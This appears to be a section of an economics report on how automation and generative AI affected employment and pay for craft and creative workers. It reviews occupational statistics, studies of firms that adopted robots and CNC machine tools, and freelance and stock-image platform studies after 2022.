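### Crafts that held up and crafts that shrank after 2019

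Results for individual crafts are more useful to a craft worker than averages. Broady and colleagues compared employment and pay in 2019 and 2024 for 70 occupations with either very high or very low scores in Tomlinson and colleagues' chatbot study. Tailors, cabinetmakers, stonemasons and illustrators scored at neither extreme, so they are left out, but the 70 include a dozen occupations that involve practised handwork or careful work with words.

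The column for all jobs subtracts the growth in total US employment, about 4.4 percent. That figure comes from Handel's total of 162.8 million jobs in 2019 and the total of 170.0 million for 2024 in *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026). The column is approximate because the totals include the self-employed and the occupational counts do not.

| Occupation | Computerisation probability | Change in employment, 2019–24 | Compared with all jobs (points) | Change in average pay |
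|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement masons and concrete finishers | 0.94 | +5% | +1 | +23% |
| Helpers to painters, plasterers and similar trades | 0.94 | −33% | −37 | +24% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | +5% | +1 | +25% |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | +9% | +5 | +20% |
| Floor sanders and finishers | 0.87 | −16% | −20 | +20% |
| Operators of computer-controlled machine tools | 0.86 | +17% | +13 | +23% |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | −33% | −37 | +22% |
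| Roofers' helpers | 0.72 | −42% | −46 | +26% |
| Foundry mould and core makers | 0.67 | −28% | −32 | +27% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | −9% | −13 | +14% |
| Editors | 0.055 | −1% | −5 | +19% |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | +4% | 0 | +16% |

Of the eight crafts with a probability of 0.7 or more, employment rose in four and fell in the other four. The forecast was most clearly wrong for machine tool operators, since Frey and Osborne's workshop had labelled their job automatable. Programmed automation also created this job, because someone has to load the machine, set it up and check the parts. Firms apparently needed more operators as they bought more of these machines.

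The forecast also gave low probabilities of automation to some occupations that then did poorly. Editors, at 0.055, did worse than the average occupation, and journalists, at 0.067, lost 6 percent of their jobs. Translators lost 9 percent of theirs. Their pay rose by 14 percent from 2019 to 2024, while US consumer prices rose by about 23 percent, so the average translator on a payroll could buy roughly 7 percent less.

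Some of the forecasts' apparent successes may have nothing to do with machines replacing workers. Chatbots can't sand floors, and robots seldom do so in people's homes. Floor sanders may have lost work to boards finished at the factory. If so, a change in the product removed the task, as with the glued jacket.

The number of roofers rose by 5 percent while the number of roofers' helpers fell by 42 percent. Working as a helper is one way into the trade, so the fall could be the start of a decline in entry like the one among English bootmakers. Alternatively, contractors who were short of staff may have promoted helpers early, so that the statistics counted them as roofers. The occupational counts cannot distinguish these explanations, though records that followed the same people from year to year could.

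Broady and colleagues report that employment fell by 3 percent in high-risk occupations and by 6 percent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in low-risk ones. These are simple averages, so small occupations count as much as large ones and a few extreme cases can distort the result. The high-risk average includes fashion and artists' models, whose number rose by 131 percent; without them it is about −6 percent. In the low-risk group, the number of prosthodontists (dentists who specialise in replacing teeth) rose by 55 percent. The medians, which extreme cases hardly affect, are about −3.5 percent for high risk, −7.5 percent for moderate risk and +0.5 percent for low risk. By this measure, low-risk occupations still did better than the others, but by a much smaller margin.

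Scores based on chatbot use did no better at predicting losses over this period. Employment rose by 4 percent in the 38 occupations with the highest scores, about as much as employment overall, and fell by 1.3 percent in the 35 with the lowest scores. Employment in the highest-scoring group peaked in 2023 and dipped slightly in 2024. The pandemic distorts the comparison because it affected physical work more. Employment in the low-scoring occupations dropped by 9.5 percent in 2020 alone.

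### Why counts of craft workers are hard to read

US statisticians heavily revised their occupational categories from 2010 and again from 2019, which is why Broady and colleagues started their comparison in 2019 instead of 2013. Such changes probably explain some odd results. For example, journalists' average pay supposedly rose by 70 percent in five years, which looks more like a change in who was counted than a pay rise. In Handel's data, the number of surgeons fell by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018, but Handel attributes this to forces other than AI because the decline began before the AI advances of the 2010s.

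The main US survey of occupations also covers only employees. It counted 40,000 interpreters and translators in 2009, while the series that includes the self-employed counted 50,900 in 2008. The survey therefore probably missed about a fifth of the profession, and the 9 percent fall after 2019 excludes freelancers. If clients cut freelance work first, the true fall is larger. If translators who lost staff jobs went freelance, fewer people stopped translating than the survey suggests, although many of them may be earning less.

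Surveys sample few workers in small trades, so their employment estimates are less precise. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* estimates that 25,530 tailors, dressmakers and custom sewers were employed, with a standard error of 5.3 percent. The true number was therefore probably between about 22,900 and 28,200. A second estimate with the same precision would have to differ by about 15 percent before anyone could be confident that the trade had changed size.

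Employment figures for cabinetmakers are even less reliable. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series based on a survey of households, puts the number of full-time cabinetmakers and bench carpenters at 43,000 in 2003 and 83,000 in 2006. The housebuilding boom would have raised demand for fitted kitchens, but much of a near doubling in three years must be due to sampling error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Woodworkers* gives 81,800 jobs in the occupation in 2025. Comparing that with the 2003 figure would suggest that employment had nearly doubled, while comparing it with the 2006 figure would suggest almost no change.

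The US had 145.4 million jobs in 2012, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by summary education and training assignment, 2012 and projected 2022*, and 170.3 million in 2025, a rise of 17 percent. A craft that kept the same headcount over those years therefore lost about 15 percent of its share of employment.

Even an accurate count of workers is not enough to separate the effect of machines from the effects of imports, fashion or booming demand. To do that, researchers have to compare firms that adopted machines with similar firms that did not, which national statistics do not allow.

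### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records are available sooner than occupational surveys and include workers' ages, so a fall in hiring can show up in them before it affects an occupation's total employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to track employment by age group from late 2022 to mid-2025 in occupations grouped by their exposure to generative AI.

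Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The estimate accounts for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, such as a drop in sales, because it compares exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm. Pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks outright rather than as an aid.

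This is the pattern one would expect from entry decline. But the affected jobs were mainly in software and customer service, and the evidence does not extend to manual crafts. Illustration and translation are exposed in the same way as software, but much of that work is freelance and does not appear in payroll data.

The timing of the decline in AI-exposed jobs is disputed. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance records to find that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Chatbots cannot have caused that part of the rise. Interest rates went up sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so. Since many of the exposed jobs are in those firms or similar ones, a slump in technology hiring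 can look like the effect of AI. Comparing jobs within a firm only partly solves this problem, because a firm that cuts back may stop hiring junior programmers first.

An early start to the slump does not rule out a later effect of AI. Interest rates become a less convincing explanation the longer young people's employment keeps falling after rates have stopped rising.

### Official projections

The US government's forecasts are much milder than Frey and Osborne's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, projects that total employment will grow by 3.5 percent from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3.1 percent in the previous projections for 2024 to 2034. The bureau expects production occupations, which include most factory crafts, to shrink by 0.4 percent because manufacturers keep installing automated machinery. It expects office and administrative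 jobs to shrink by 4 percent, the fastest fall of any major group. In arts, design and media, it expects that generative AI "may limit demand for some jobs".

These projections are of little use for judging the effects of machines that learn, because they assume that productivity and technology will keep improving at their historical pace. The bureau says that it has no data on how AI will affect productivity in each industry, and that it adjusts for new technologies only when the evidence is convincing. It also warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it used to. A near-zero figure for production workers is therefore what one would expect from decades of programmed automation, and does not estimate what robots trained on demonstrations could do.

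The bureau's record suggests a similar caution about steep declines. For the 27 occupations in Handel's study, it had projected combined growth of 7.8 percent between 2008 and 2018, very close to the actual 7.5 percent. Individual occupations came out quite differently:

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Welders | −2.3% | −0.9% |
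| Journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

The projections were accurate for welders, whose number barely changed, but far too mild for every occupation in the table that fell sharply. Frey and Osborne had complained that official projections lag behind technology, and for these occupations the complaint was fair. The projection for translators erred in the opposite direction. The bureau then projected a further rise of 20 percent for 2019 to 2029, but halfway through that period the number of translators on payrolls had fallen by 9 percent. A mild official projection is therefore weak evidence that employment of illustrators or designers will not fall sharply.

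The spread of AI is creating work for the building trades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists data centres for AI among the reasons it expects construction employment to grow between 2023 and 2033, along with renewable energy and infrastructure for electric vehicles. ACTE's *BLS Releases 2024-34 Employment Projections* (2025), from an American association for vocational education, reports a projected gain of 77,400 electricians between 2024 and 2034. Construction and extraction occupations employed 6.4 million people in May 2025 at an average wage of $65,360, a little below the national average of $69,770, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages — May 2025* (2026).

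Much of this demand depends on how long technology companies keep building. A data centre needs many electricians during construction but far fewer once it is running. The boom makes employment in these trades a poor test of automation. If robots began to install cable trays next year and halved the labour in that task, the number of electricians could still rise while the boom continued, and the effect would appear in the statistics only when the boom ended.

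## Studies of workshops and factories that adopted automation

To isolate a machine's effect on employment, economists follow individual factories and compare those that bought the machine with similar ones that did not. Firms that buy robots or computer-controlled machine tools usually employ more people afterwards. Skilled production workers often do worse than their firms, in pay or in their share of the jobs, though not in every country.

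This evidence is about programmed machines, and it covers machinists and welders much better than tailors or cabinetmakers.

### How the comparison works and how it can mislead

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose a machine shop with 50 workers buys its first robot and has 54 workers four years later, while similar shops without robots grow from 50 to 51. The estimated effect of the robot is 4 − 1 = 3 workers, or 6 percent. The subtraction removes anything that affected all the shops, such as a recession. The method assumes that, without the robot, the first shop would have grown no faster than the others.

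That assumption often fails because firms that buy machines tend to be growing already. A shop that has just won a large contract will probably hire people and order equipment in the same year, and a careless comparison would attribute the hiring to the equipment. *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum, 2021) shows how much the choice of comparison firms matters. Humlum used Danish customs records to identify firms that had imported industrial robots. The table compares 454 of them, in the year before they bought robots, with random firms in the same industries and with firms chosen for their similar sales and production payroll over the previous three years.

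| | Future robot buyers | Random firms | Matched firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of employees | 58 | 11 | 56 |
| Production workers' share of the wage bill | 40% | 47% | 41% |
| Technicians' and engineers' share | 16% | 7% | 14% |

The firms that bought automation equipment were already five times the size of the randomly chosen firms. Matching firms on their past removes that difference, but firms with the same past can still have different plans, and the records don't show which managers expected a large order.

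The comparison also goes wrong if the firms without robots compete with the firm that has one. Suppose two shops have 50 workers each. One buys a robot, takes some of the other's customers and grows to 53 workers, while the other shrinks to 45. The estimated effect of the robot is then eight extra jobs, although the buyer gained three and the two shops together lost two.

### Finnish firms that won or lost a grant

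Firms that buy machines may already be growing, so one way to study the machines' effects is to compare firms that all wanted one. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants*, studied small and medium-sized Finnish manufacturers that applied for European Union grants to buy machinery between 1994 and 2018. They used machine learning to estimate each firm's chance of winning from the text of the report officials wrote on its application, then compared winners with losers whose reports were similar.

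Winning a grant raised employment by 23 percent. The researchers found no change in the share of production workers, average education or labour's share of income. Firms needed trained machinists and skilled welders both before and after the investment. Revenue rose but productivity did not, which suggests that the firms increased output rather than making the same things with fewer people. In their applications, 74 percent of firms mentioned expansion and only 14 percent gave reasons related to the workforce. A piston manufacturer that bought a robot and a computer-controlled machine told the researchers that "with the old technologies, we couldn't make these pistons".

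*New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that most of the workers were production workers, typically with vocational training. At the piston factory, they had to learn to use the robot and the new machine tool. Every €100,000 in grants led to about 2.3 jobs over five years.

This is probably the strongest evidence that a machine can help skilled manual workers, but it applies to a particular kind of investment. The average grant was about €80,000 and paid for upgrades at firms that already had some modern equipment. Most of these firms made specialised parts in small batches, as many craft workshops do, so the results may not hold for mass production. In the few firms that set out specifically to automate, demand for skills rose.

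The measures of skill are also fairly imprecise. A machinist who used to guide the cutter by hand and now loads blocks into a machine has the same education and probably the same job title, so the change would not show up in a study of education and occupations.

### British factories and their competitors

*Anatomy of Automation* (Baksy, Chandler and Lambert, 2025) uses a telephone survey by a trade publisher that sells the results to advertisers. The data cover nearly 27,000 British manufacturing sites from 2005 to 2023 and include each site's number of computer-controlled machine tools and, in later years, whether it has robots. The survey misses many sites with fewer than ten employees, and most craft workshops are probably that small.

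Baksy and colleagues compared sites that bought a machine with sites in the same industry and year that had not, adjusting for each site's growth just beforehand. The table shows the extra employment at the sites that bought one.

| Event | Soon after purchase | Four years later |
|---|---|---|
| First computer-controlled machine tool | +5% | +6% |
| More such tools at a site that already had them | +6% | +9% |
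| First industrial robot | +5% | +8% |

The gains were slightly smaller, but still clear, when the researchers compared buyers only with sites that bought the same technology later. This is a stricter test because both groups were the kind of firm that automates. The researchers do not claim to have proved cause and effect, because a surge in demand could still have prompted both the purchase and the hiring. They think this unlikely because installing such machines takes months or years of planning, though firms can also plan their hiring in advance.

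When a site bought its first machine tool, production workers kept their share of production, engineering and design jobs. When a site that already had machine tools bought more, that share fell by about 8 percentage points over six years. For example, if such a site started with 80 production workers and 20 engineers and designers, then grew by 9 percent while the production share fell to 72 percent, it would end up with about 78 production workers and 31 engineers and designers. Baksy and colleagues suggest that firms at first fit a new machine into their existing routines and later learn to reorganise the work around it. If they are right, studies that follow a firm for only a year or two after its first purchase will make automation look better for craft workers than it is.

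Four years after a site bought machine tools, employment at its competitors, meaning other sites in the same narrowly defined industry, was also about 3 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The effect for robots was smaller and could be due to chance. For whole industries, the estimates were mostly positive, but the one for machine tools was clearly different from zero under only one of three definitions of a large increase in automation. The evidence against job losses is therefore stronger than the evidence for job gains. After large increases in robot use, production workers' share of an industry's jobs fell.

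Some of the extra British jobs may have come at the expense of factories abroad, which the survey does not cover.

### Danish robots and the pay of production workers

Humlum compared firms that bought robots with similar firms that had not. After buying robots, a firm's sales rose by about 20 percent and its total wage bill by 8 percent. Its spending on production workers, such as welders and assemblers, fell by about 20 percent, while its spending on engineers, researchers and skilled technicians rose by about 30 percent. If anything, these figures are too small, because about a tenth of the comparison firms also bought robots within four years.

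To estimate the effect on the whole country, Humlum built a model of the Danish economy in which firms choose whether to buy robots and workers choose whether to change occupation. In the model, robots had raised average real wages by 0.8 percent by 2019 but had lowered those of production workers in manufacturing, about 3 percent of the workforce, by 5.4 percent. Older production workers lost the most because they had spent years learning skills that other occupations did not reward and had little time left to learn new ones. Young workers could move into technical jobs whose pay was rising. If nobody had been able to change occupation, production workers' wages would have fallen by about 40 percent. These national estimates depend on the model's assumptions, such as how strongly workers respond to differences in pay, whereas the changes in firms' wage bills come directly from the records.

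Barth et al. (2026) compared pay within manufacturing firms and found that when firms introduced robots, the wages of skilled manual workers with vocational qualifications fell, while other groups saw little change. In the Netherlands, the number of robots per 10,000 industrial workers rose from 12 in 1993 to 209 in 2020 (Acemoglu et al., 2025). *The effects of automation on worker wages* (Madon, 2025) cites research in the Netherlands showing that manual workers whose routine tasks were taken over by robots earned less and were less likely to be in work.

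Researchers studying Finnish firms found that skilled manual workers' share of jobs did not change, while Barth et al. found that such workers' pay fell. Both could be true, because the Finnish firms mostly used their machines to make new products, and pay can fall while the share of jobs stays the same.

### American machinists

Machine tools are an especially useful case for studying craft work because automated machines took over a practised manual skill. In the mid-twentieth century, a machinist read an engineering drawing and moved the wheels and levers of a lathe or milling machine to cut the part. Computer numerical control (CNC) puts those movements into a program, which a less skilled person can then run. The US Air Force paid for the first such machine in the early 1950s because it wanted helicopter parts more precise than skilled operators could readily make.

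Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, a working paper that they revised in 2024, studied whole industries rather than individual firms. They took the mix of tools that each metalworking industry owned in 1958, before CNC spread, and combined it with the speed at which each type of tool became computerised worldwide:

exposure = sum over tool types of (share of the industry's tools in 1958 × share of that type that is CNC)

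If lathes made up 30 percent of an industry's tools and 80 percent of lathes were CNC, lathes would add 24 percentage points to the industry's exposure. The researchers measured the CNC share of each type of tool from Japanese, German and Italian exports to limit the influence of conditions in American industry. Those conditions could still have had some influence, since the United States bought about 40 percent of Japan's exported machine tools. By 1990, exposure was roughly 10 points higher in aircraft manufacturing than in car manufacturing. The table shows the outcomes associated with a 10-point difference in exposure, with the researchers' estimates converted to percentages.

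| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Value produced per worker | +9% |
| Production workers | −11% |
| All workers | −6%, but could be zero |
| Workers with at most a high-school diploma | −14% to −21% |
| College graduates | +19% |
| Workers outside unions | −15% |
| Union members | No clear change |

An earlier version, *Automation After the Assembly Line*, reported that total employment had risen, but that result did not remain after the revision. The fall in production jobs did remain, and it also appears in the version that Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2025) published in an economics journal. The analysis covers only seven metalworking industries, so one unusual industry can change a result. For example, the rise in college graduates disappears if the researchers leave out makers of precision mechanisms.

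About 45 percent of metalworkers belonged to unions in the early 1970s. Boustan and colleagues could not tell whether unions slowed the machines' arrival or protected members afterwards, but they think protection is more likely. In 1984, when General Motors planned to bring CNC tools into its plant in Linden, New Jersey, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees and did not oppose the tools. By 2010, when robots were spreading, about 10 percent of workers in the industry were unionised, so most would no longer have had that protection.

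Some metalworkers went back to school. Among men without a bachelor's degree whose current or last job was in metal manufacturing, about 5 percent were enrolled in higher education on average. An increase of 10 points in exposure raised that share by 2.5 points, mostly through enrollment in full-time, four-year degrees. Such a degree is a long and expensive way to replace a skill learned on the job, and a machinist in his fifties would have had few years to recover the cost.

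Earlier plant studies cited by Boustan and colleagues reached different conclusions about how CNC affected the skill of machine operators. One found that shops with CNC replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders. Another, of valve makers, found that plants with CNC sought operators with more skill. The difference may come from who writes the programs. The job takes more skill if the operator also programs the machine and sets it up, but if an engineer does the programming, the operator mostly loads and unloads metal.

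The order in which workshops computerised their tools also fits the distinction between precision in a fixed position and precision by touch. Lathes, which cut a spinning piece of metal, were among the first, while grinding was harder to automate. CNC reached woodworking decades after metalworking, partly because wood is irregular. By 2023, however, about 42 percent of the British timber and furniture workers in Baksy and colleagues' data were at sites with at least one CNC tool, compared with about 25 percent in clothing and footwear.

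### Why the firm, the industry and the region give different answers

A single firm can win customers from its rivals, as the carving workshop could, but a whole trade cannot. If a manufacturer's sales respond to its price with an elasticity of 4, as Humlum assumes, a 6 percent cost cut raises the value of its sales by about 20 percent (0.94^(1−4) ≈ 1.20). The elasticity for a whole trade is usually much lower, so the same machines could reduce total employment in the trade. Two teams of economists found that automating firms in France took business from competitors, but the teams disagreed about whether total employment in the industry rose or fell.

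Boustan and colleagues compared 722 American commuting zones (areas where people both live and work) between 1970 and 2000. In zones with 3 points more CNC exposure, the share of the population working in metal manufacturing fell by a further 3.2 points, compared with an average fall of 4.7 points. Total employment hardly changed, because jobs grew in other kinds of manufacturing and, for men, in wholesale and retail trade. The researchers interpret this as metalworkers moving into other industries. But the census totals would be the same if laid-off machinists stopped working and other people took the new jobs, and the totals do not measure whether those jobs paid a machinist's wage.

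Acemoglu and Restrepo, cited by Baksy and colleagues, found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers in an area of the United States reduced the share of its people in work by 0.4 percentage points. A similar study in Germany found no loss of total employment. Boustan and colleagues point to stronger unions and employment protection in countries such as Germany as a likely reason for the difference. Job losses can also spread within a region because displaced workers spend less in local shops.

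### The falling pay of craft workers worldwide

Comparisons of existing factories miss crafts that disappear because their workshops close. *Deskilling among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst, 2020) compares occupations rather than firms with and without machines, using wages from 169 countries between 1953 and 2008 and employment from 146 countries between 1960 and 2016.

In the 1950s, craft workers in manufacturing earned about 16 percent more than the average manufacturing wage in their country, and other production workers about 12 percent less. A craft worker earned roughly a third more than a machine operator or labourer. In textiles, for example, loom fixers set up, adjusted and repaired the looms, while weavers tended them and reported faults. Since the 1950s, craft workers' pay and employment have fallen relative to those of other production workers, in both rich and poor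 countries.

The fall coincided with a rise in capital per worker, and Kunst interprets it as machines replacing craft tasks. This is an association, so other changes that came with larger factories, such as a finer division of labour, may explain part of the fall. Kunst found little sign that machine operators gained comparable skills. The new skilled tasks mostly went to office and technical staff with more schooling, leaving fewer factory jobs in which someone with little formal education could learn a well-paid trade.

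The wage figures may understate the loss. Research that Kunst cites shows that the people who stay in a shrinking occupation tend to be the better-paid ones, which keeps the average wage higher.

### Robots, AI and the missing studies of machines that learn

Robots and AI affect different skilled workers. In *Impact of Robots and Artificial Intelligence on Labor and Skill Demand*, Lábaj, Oleš and Procházka (2024) measured the exposure of British occupations to each technology by using software to count the patents closest in meaning to descriptions of each occupation's tasks. Exposure to robots was highest among workers in the middle of the pay scale, including the skilled metal and electrical trades. Exposure to AI rose steadily with pay, and people in culture and media were much more exposed to AI than to robots. The group that includes skilled textile workers scored low on both. The researchers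 attribute such low scores to the need for empathy and personal contact, but this is a poor explanation for sewing, for which inventors may have patented few machines.

Over five years, wage-bill growth was about 0.27 percentage points lower in occupations with 10 percent more robot exposure, and about 0.43 points lower in those with 10 percent more AI exposure. Both estimates are imprecise, and the one for robots could easily be zero. The two estimates are on different scales, so they do not show that AI did more harm. The patent data cover 1980 to 2020 and the wage data cover 2012 to 2022, so the AI result is not evidence about image generators or chatbots, which employers had hardly begun to use by then.

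None of these studies of adopting firms isolates the effect of machines that learn. The British survey counts a welding arm that repeats a fixed program the same as one with a trained vision system, and Baksy and colleagues warn against applying their results to AI. The main British and Danish estimates cover the four years after a firm's purchase, so nobody can produce equivalent results for robots installed in 2024 until 2028.

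Danish firms spent about $600,000 on average on robot hardware, and by a common rule of thumb the hardware is only a third of the total cost, with installation and integration making up the rest. These costs helped to keep robots in large firms. A robot that a carpenter could teach by demonstration might avoid much of the integration cost, and could then be worth buying for workshops too small to appear in these studies.

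## Studies of illustrators, designers, translators and other creative workers since 2022

Generative AI reached creative workers within months of its release, so they are the first craft workers for whom economists can measure how learning machines affected demand. Clients on freelance platforms posted fewer writing jobs soon after the tools appeared and, in most studies, fewer image-making jobs. The number of jobs fell more than the pay for each one, and a strong record did not reliably protect a freelancer. Employed artists seem to have been much less affected, at least up to 2024.

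### Reading a before-and-after table

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, the method used in the factory studies. Researchers choose one kind of work that a new tool can do and another that it does less well, then compare how demand for each changed after the tool came out. The usual starting dates are April 2022, when OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, and November 2022, when it released ChatGPT.

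Suppose a platform's monthly job posts changed like this (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of work | Posts before | Posts after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2,000 | 1,360 | 0.68 |
| Video editing | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 |

Illustration posts fell by 32 percent, but video editing posts fell by 20 percent, perhaps because clients were spending less on everything. If illustration had followed video editing, it would have had 1,600 posts. The estimated effect of the image generator is therefore the missing 240, or 15 percent:

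0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85

Researchers usually get the same answer from logarithms, since ln 0.68 − ln 0.80 ≈ −0.163, and e^(−0.163) − 1 ≈ −15 percent. Subtracting the raw counts would wrongly attribute 440 lost posts to the generator, because illustration started out twice as large and would have lost more posts in any slump. A reported effect of 15 percent also understates illustrators' total loss, which was nearly a third of their posts.

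The estimate assumes that AI did not affect video editing, the comparison group. But cheap pictures may have led clients to commission more videos. If video editing would have dropped to 700 posts without AI, illustration would have dropped to 1,400 anyway, and the generator reduced illustration posts by only 3 percent. If AI instead took some of the video work, and video editing would otherwise have stood at 900 posts, the generator reduced illustration posts by 24 percent.

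### Fewer jobs for writers and image makers

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 on Upwork, a platform where clients hire people for short remote jobs. They chose a freelance market because it should react early to generative AI. An employee's contract is rigid and covers many different tasks, so an employer cannot quickly drop the one that AI can do, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*

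| Change relative to less affected freelancers | Writers, editors and proofreaders after ChatGPT | Designers, image editors and artists after DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New jobs per month | −2.0% | −2.1% |
| Monthly earnings | −5.2% | −5.2% |

Two groups of workers had almost the same losses after two different releases, which makes a coincidence less likely. The losses grew over the following months.

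The 2 percent decline understates the losses. These freelancers start a job only once every two or three months, so most monthly job counts are zero, and a percentage calculated on a scale that allows for zeros is hard to interpret. The chance that a writer got any new job in a given month is a clearer measure, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth. Writers who did get work had 4.7 percent fewer jobs and earned about 5.1 percent less, so their pay per job hardly changed, though the earnings figure is imprecise. The sample also includes only people who still had an active profile in April 2023. If some of the worst-hit freelancers had closed their accounts by then, the true losses were larger.

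In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) found that posts for writing and coding jobs on a large platform fell by 21 percent, relative to jobs that need more manual skill, within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image making fell by 17 percent after the image generators appeared. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, the data cover 1.4 million posts between July 2021 and July 2023, and posts for writing fell most, by about 30 percent.

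The gap between 2 percent and 21 percent is smaller than it seems, because Hui and colleagues measured what happened to individual freelancers, while Demirci and colleagues measured the jobs clients posted. A client can post a job and hire nobody, so posts can fall faster than hires. And if some freelancers leave the platform, those who stay split the remaining work.

The evidence is less consistent for images than for writing. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found that posts for image-related work fell by only about 0.2 percent after the first public image generator. They estimated a clearly larger fall in completed hires, but still concluded that the generators of the time were not powerful enough to affect many jobs. A small first effect is plausible because early generators struggled with hands and lettering, but the finding may not hold in 2026.

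Teutloff and colleagues divided freelance work by skill and by length of job. According to the summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), demand fell for skills that generative AI can replace, such as writing and translation, most of all for short jobs. In work that AI complements, such as programming machine-learning systems, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

### Whether a good record protected freelancers

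Hui and colleagues found that better freelancers were not protected from losses. They used six measures of quality, including past earnings, the client's rating of success, the hourly rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. Where they found a difference, the more successful freelancers mostly lost more, though many of these estimates could be due to chance.

For image workers, they report that each extra 1 percent of past earnings went with a further 3.3 percent loss of monthly income. This is not believable as stated, because a designer who had earned a tenth more than a colleague would have lost an extra third of their income. The figure makes sense if it refers to one step on a natural logarithmic scale, which multiplies past earnings by about 2.7.

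They offer several explanations. Successful freelancers may do jobs that are easier to replace. Weaker freelancers may have taken up the tools sooner and narrowed the gap in quality. Price may also be the reason, since successful freelancers charge more and did not cut their rates much, so a client saves more by replacing one with a subscription. The data do not show who used AI, so they cannot separate these explanations.

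AI-written applications may also matter. A freelancer used to be able to stand out with a careful proposal that showed an understanding of the client's problem. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examines what happens to such signals on the platform Freelancer.com when AI can write the application. If every proposal reads well, an able newcomer without reviews has few other ways to show ability. This should hurt experts with long records less, so it does not explain why top freelancers did no better.

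Yiu and coauthors, cited in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), found that exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts. Field-specific skill made this harder. A craft worker who has drawn botanical plates for twenty years, for example, has more to lose than a general designer and fewer other places to use the skill.

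### An image marketplace that admitted AI pictures

In all the platform studies, researchers have to guess which work AI affected, but on one marketplace for stock images, the rules determined which markets allowed AI images. Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses license for articles and advertisements. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept images made with generative AI if the artists labelled them, and the change took effect about six months later. It excluded AI images from markets for pictures of real brands, such as Starbucks, because of legal concerns.

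Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, treated each search term, such as "tennis ball" or "road rage", as a market. They compared 1,445 ordinary markets with 395 branded ones, using data on about 3.3 million images. The Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026) gives their latest estimates:

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
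| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

The 2025 version showed the same pattern, but the sizes of the changes were quite different. For example, total sales rose by about 48 percent in that version, so the numbers are rough estimates.

Total sales grew a great deal, but not for the artists who were already on the platform. The platform charges the same for every image, so the growth must have come from a wider or better choice of images, not lower prices. Sales of images made without AI fell by 28 percent and the number of artists making them fell by 29 percent, so sales per remaining artist stayed about the same (0.72 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.01). Some of the artists who stopped making them may still be on the platform, since an artist who switches entirely to AI images also disappears from the second column.

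Output dropped before the platform accepted any AI images. In the 2025 version, production in the ordinary markets fell by about 11 percent relative to branded ones in the first six months after the announcement. Artists may have given up in anticipation, or buyers may already have been making pictures for themselves elsewhere.

On this platform the weaker artists seem to have left first. Goldberg and Lam trained a model on past sales to predict which pictures buyers would choose, and by this measure the average quality of images made without AI rose slightly. On Upwork, by contrast, the best freelancers did no better than the rest. Uniform pricing might explain the difference. A buyer of stock images pays the same for an excellent photograph as for a dull one, so has no reason to give up the excellent one, whereas excellent illustrators on Upwork charge more.

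Their comparison of small and large markets is the closest thing to a test of whether unusual work is safer. These figures convert the estimates in the 2025 version to percentages:

| | Smaller markets | Larger markets |
|---|---|---|
| All images produced | +163% | +85% |
| Images produced without AI | −13% | −25% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −23% | −38% |

Goldberg and Lam warn that small, niche markets are particularly at risk, because AI production grew fastest there and a non-AI image's chance of selling fell more than in large markets. But production and sales of non-AI images fell less in the small markets. In the newer estimates, artists who do not use AI respond by moving into niches, while AI images cluster in a few kinds of picture. Niches therefore seem to offer these artists partial protection, but may become crowded.

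Pictures of people need a signed release from the person shown, which is hard to get for an AI-generated face. In markets for such pictures, production without AI fell by about 17 percent, compared with 23 percent in other markets. Sales of images made without AI fell by nearly a third in both, so the rule kept more photographers working but did not reduce their loss of sales.

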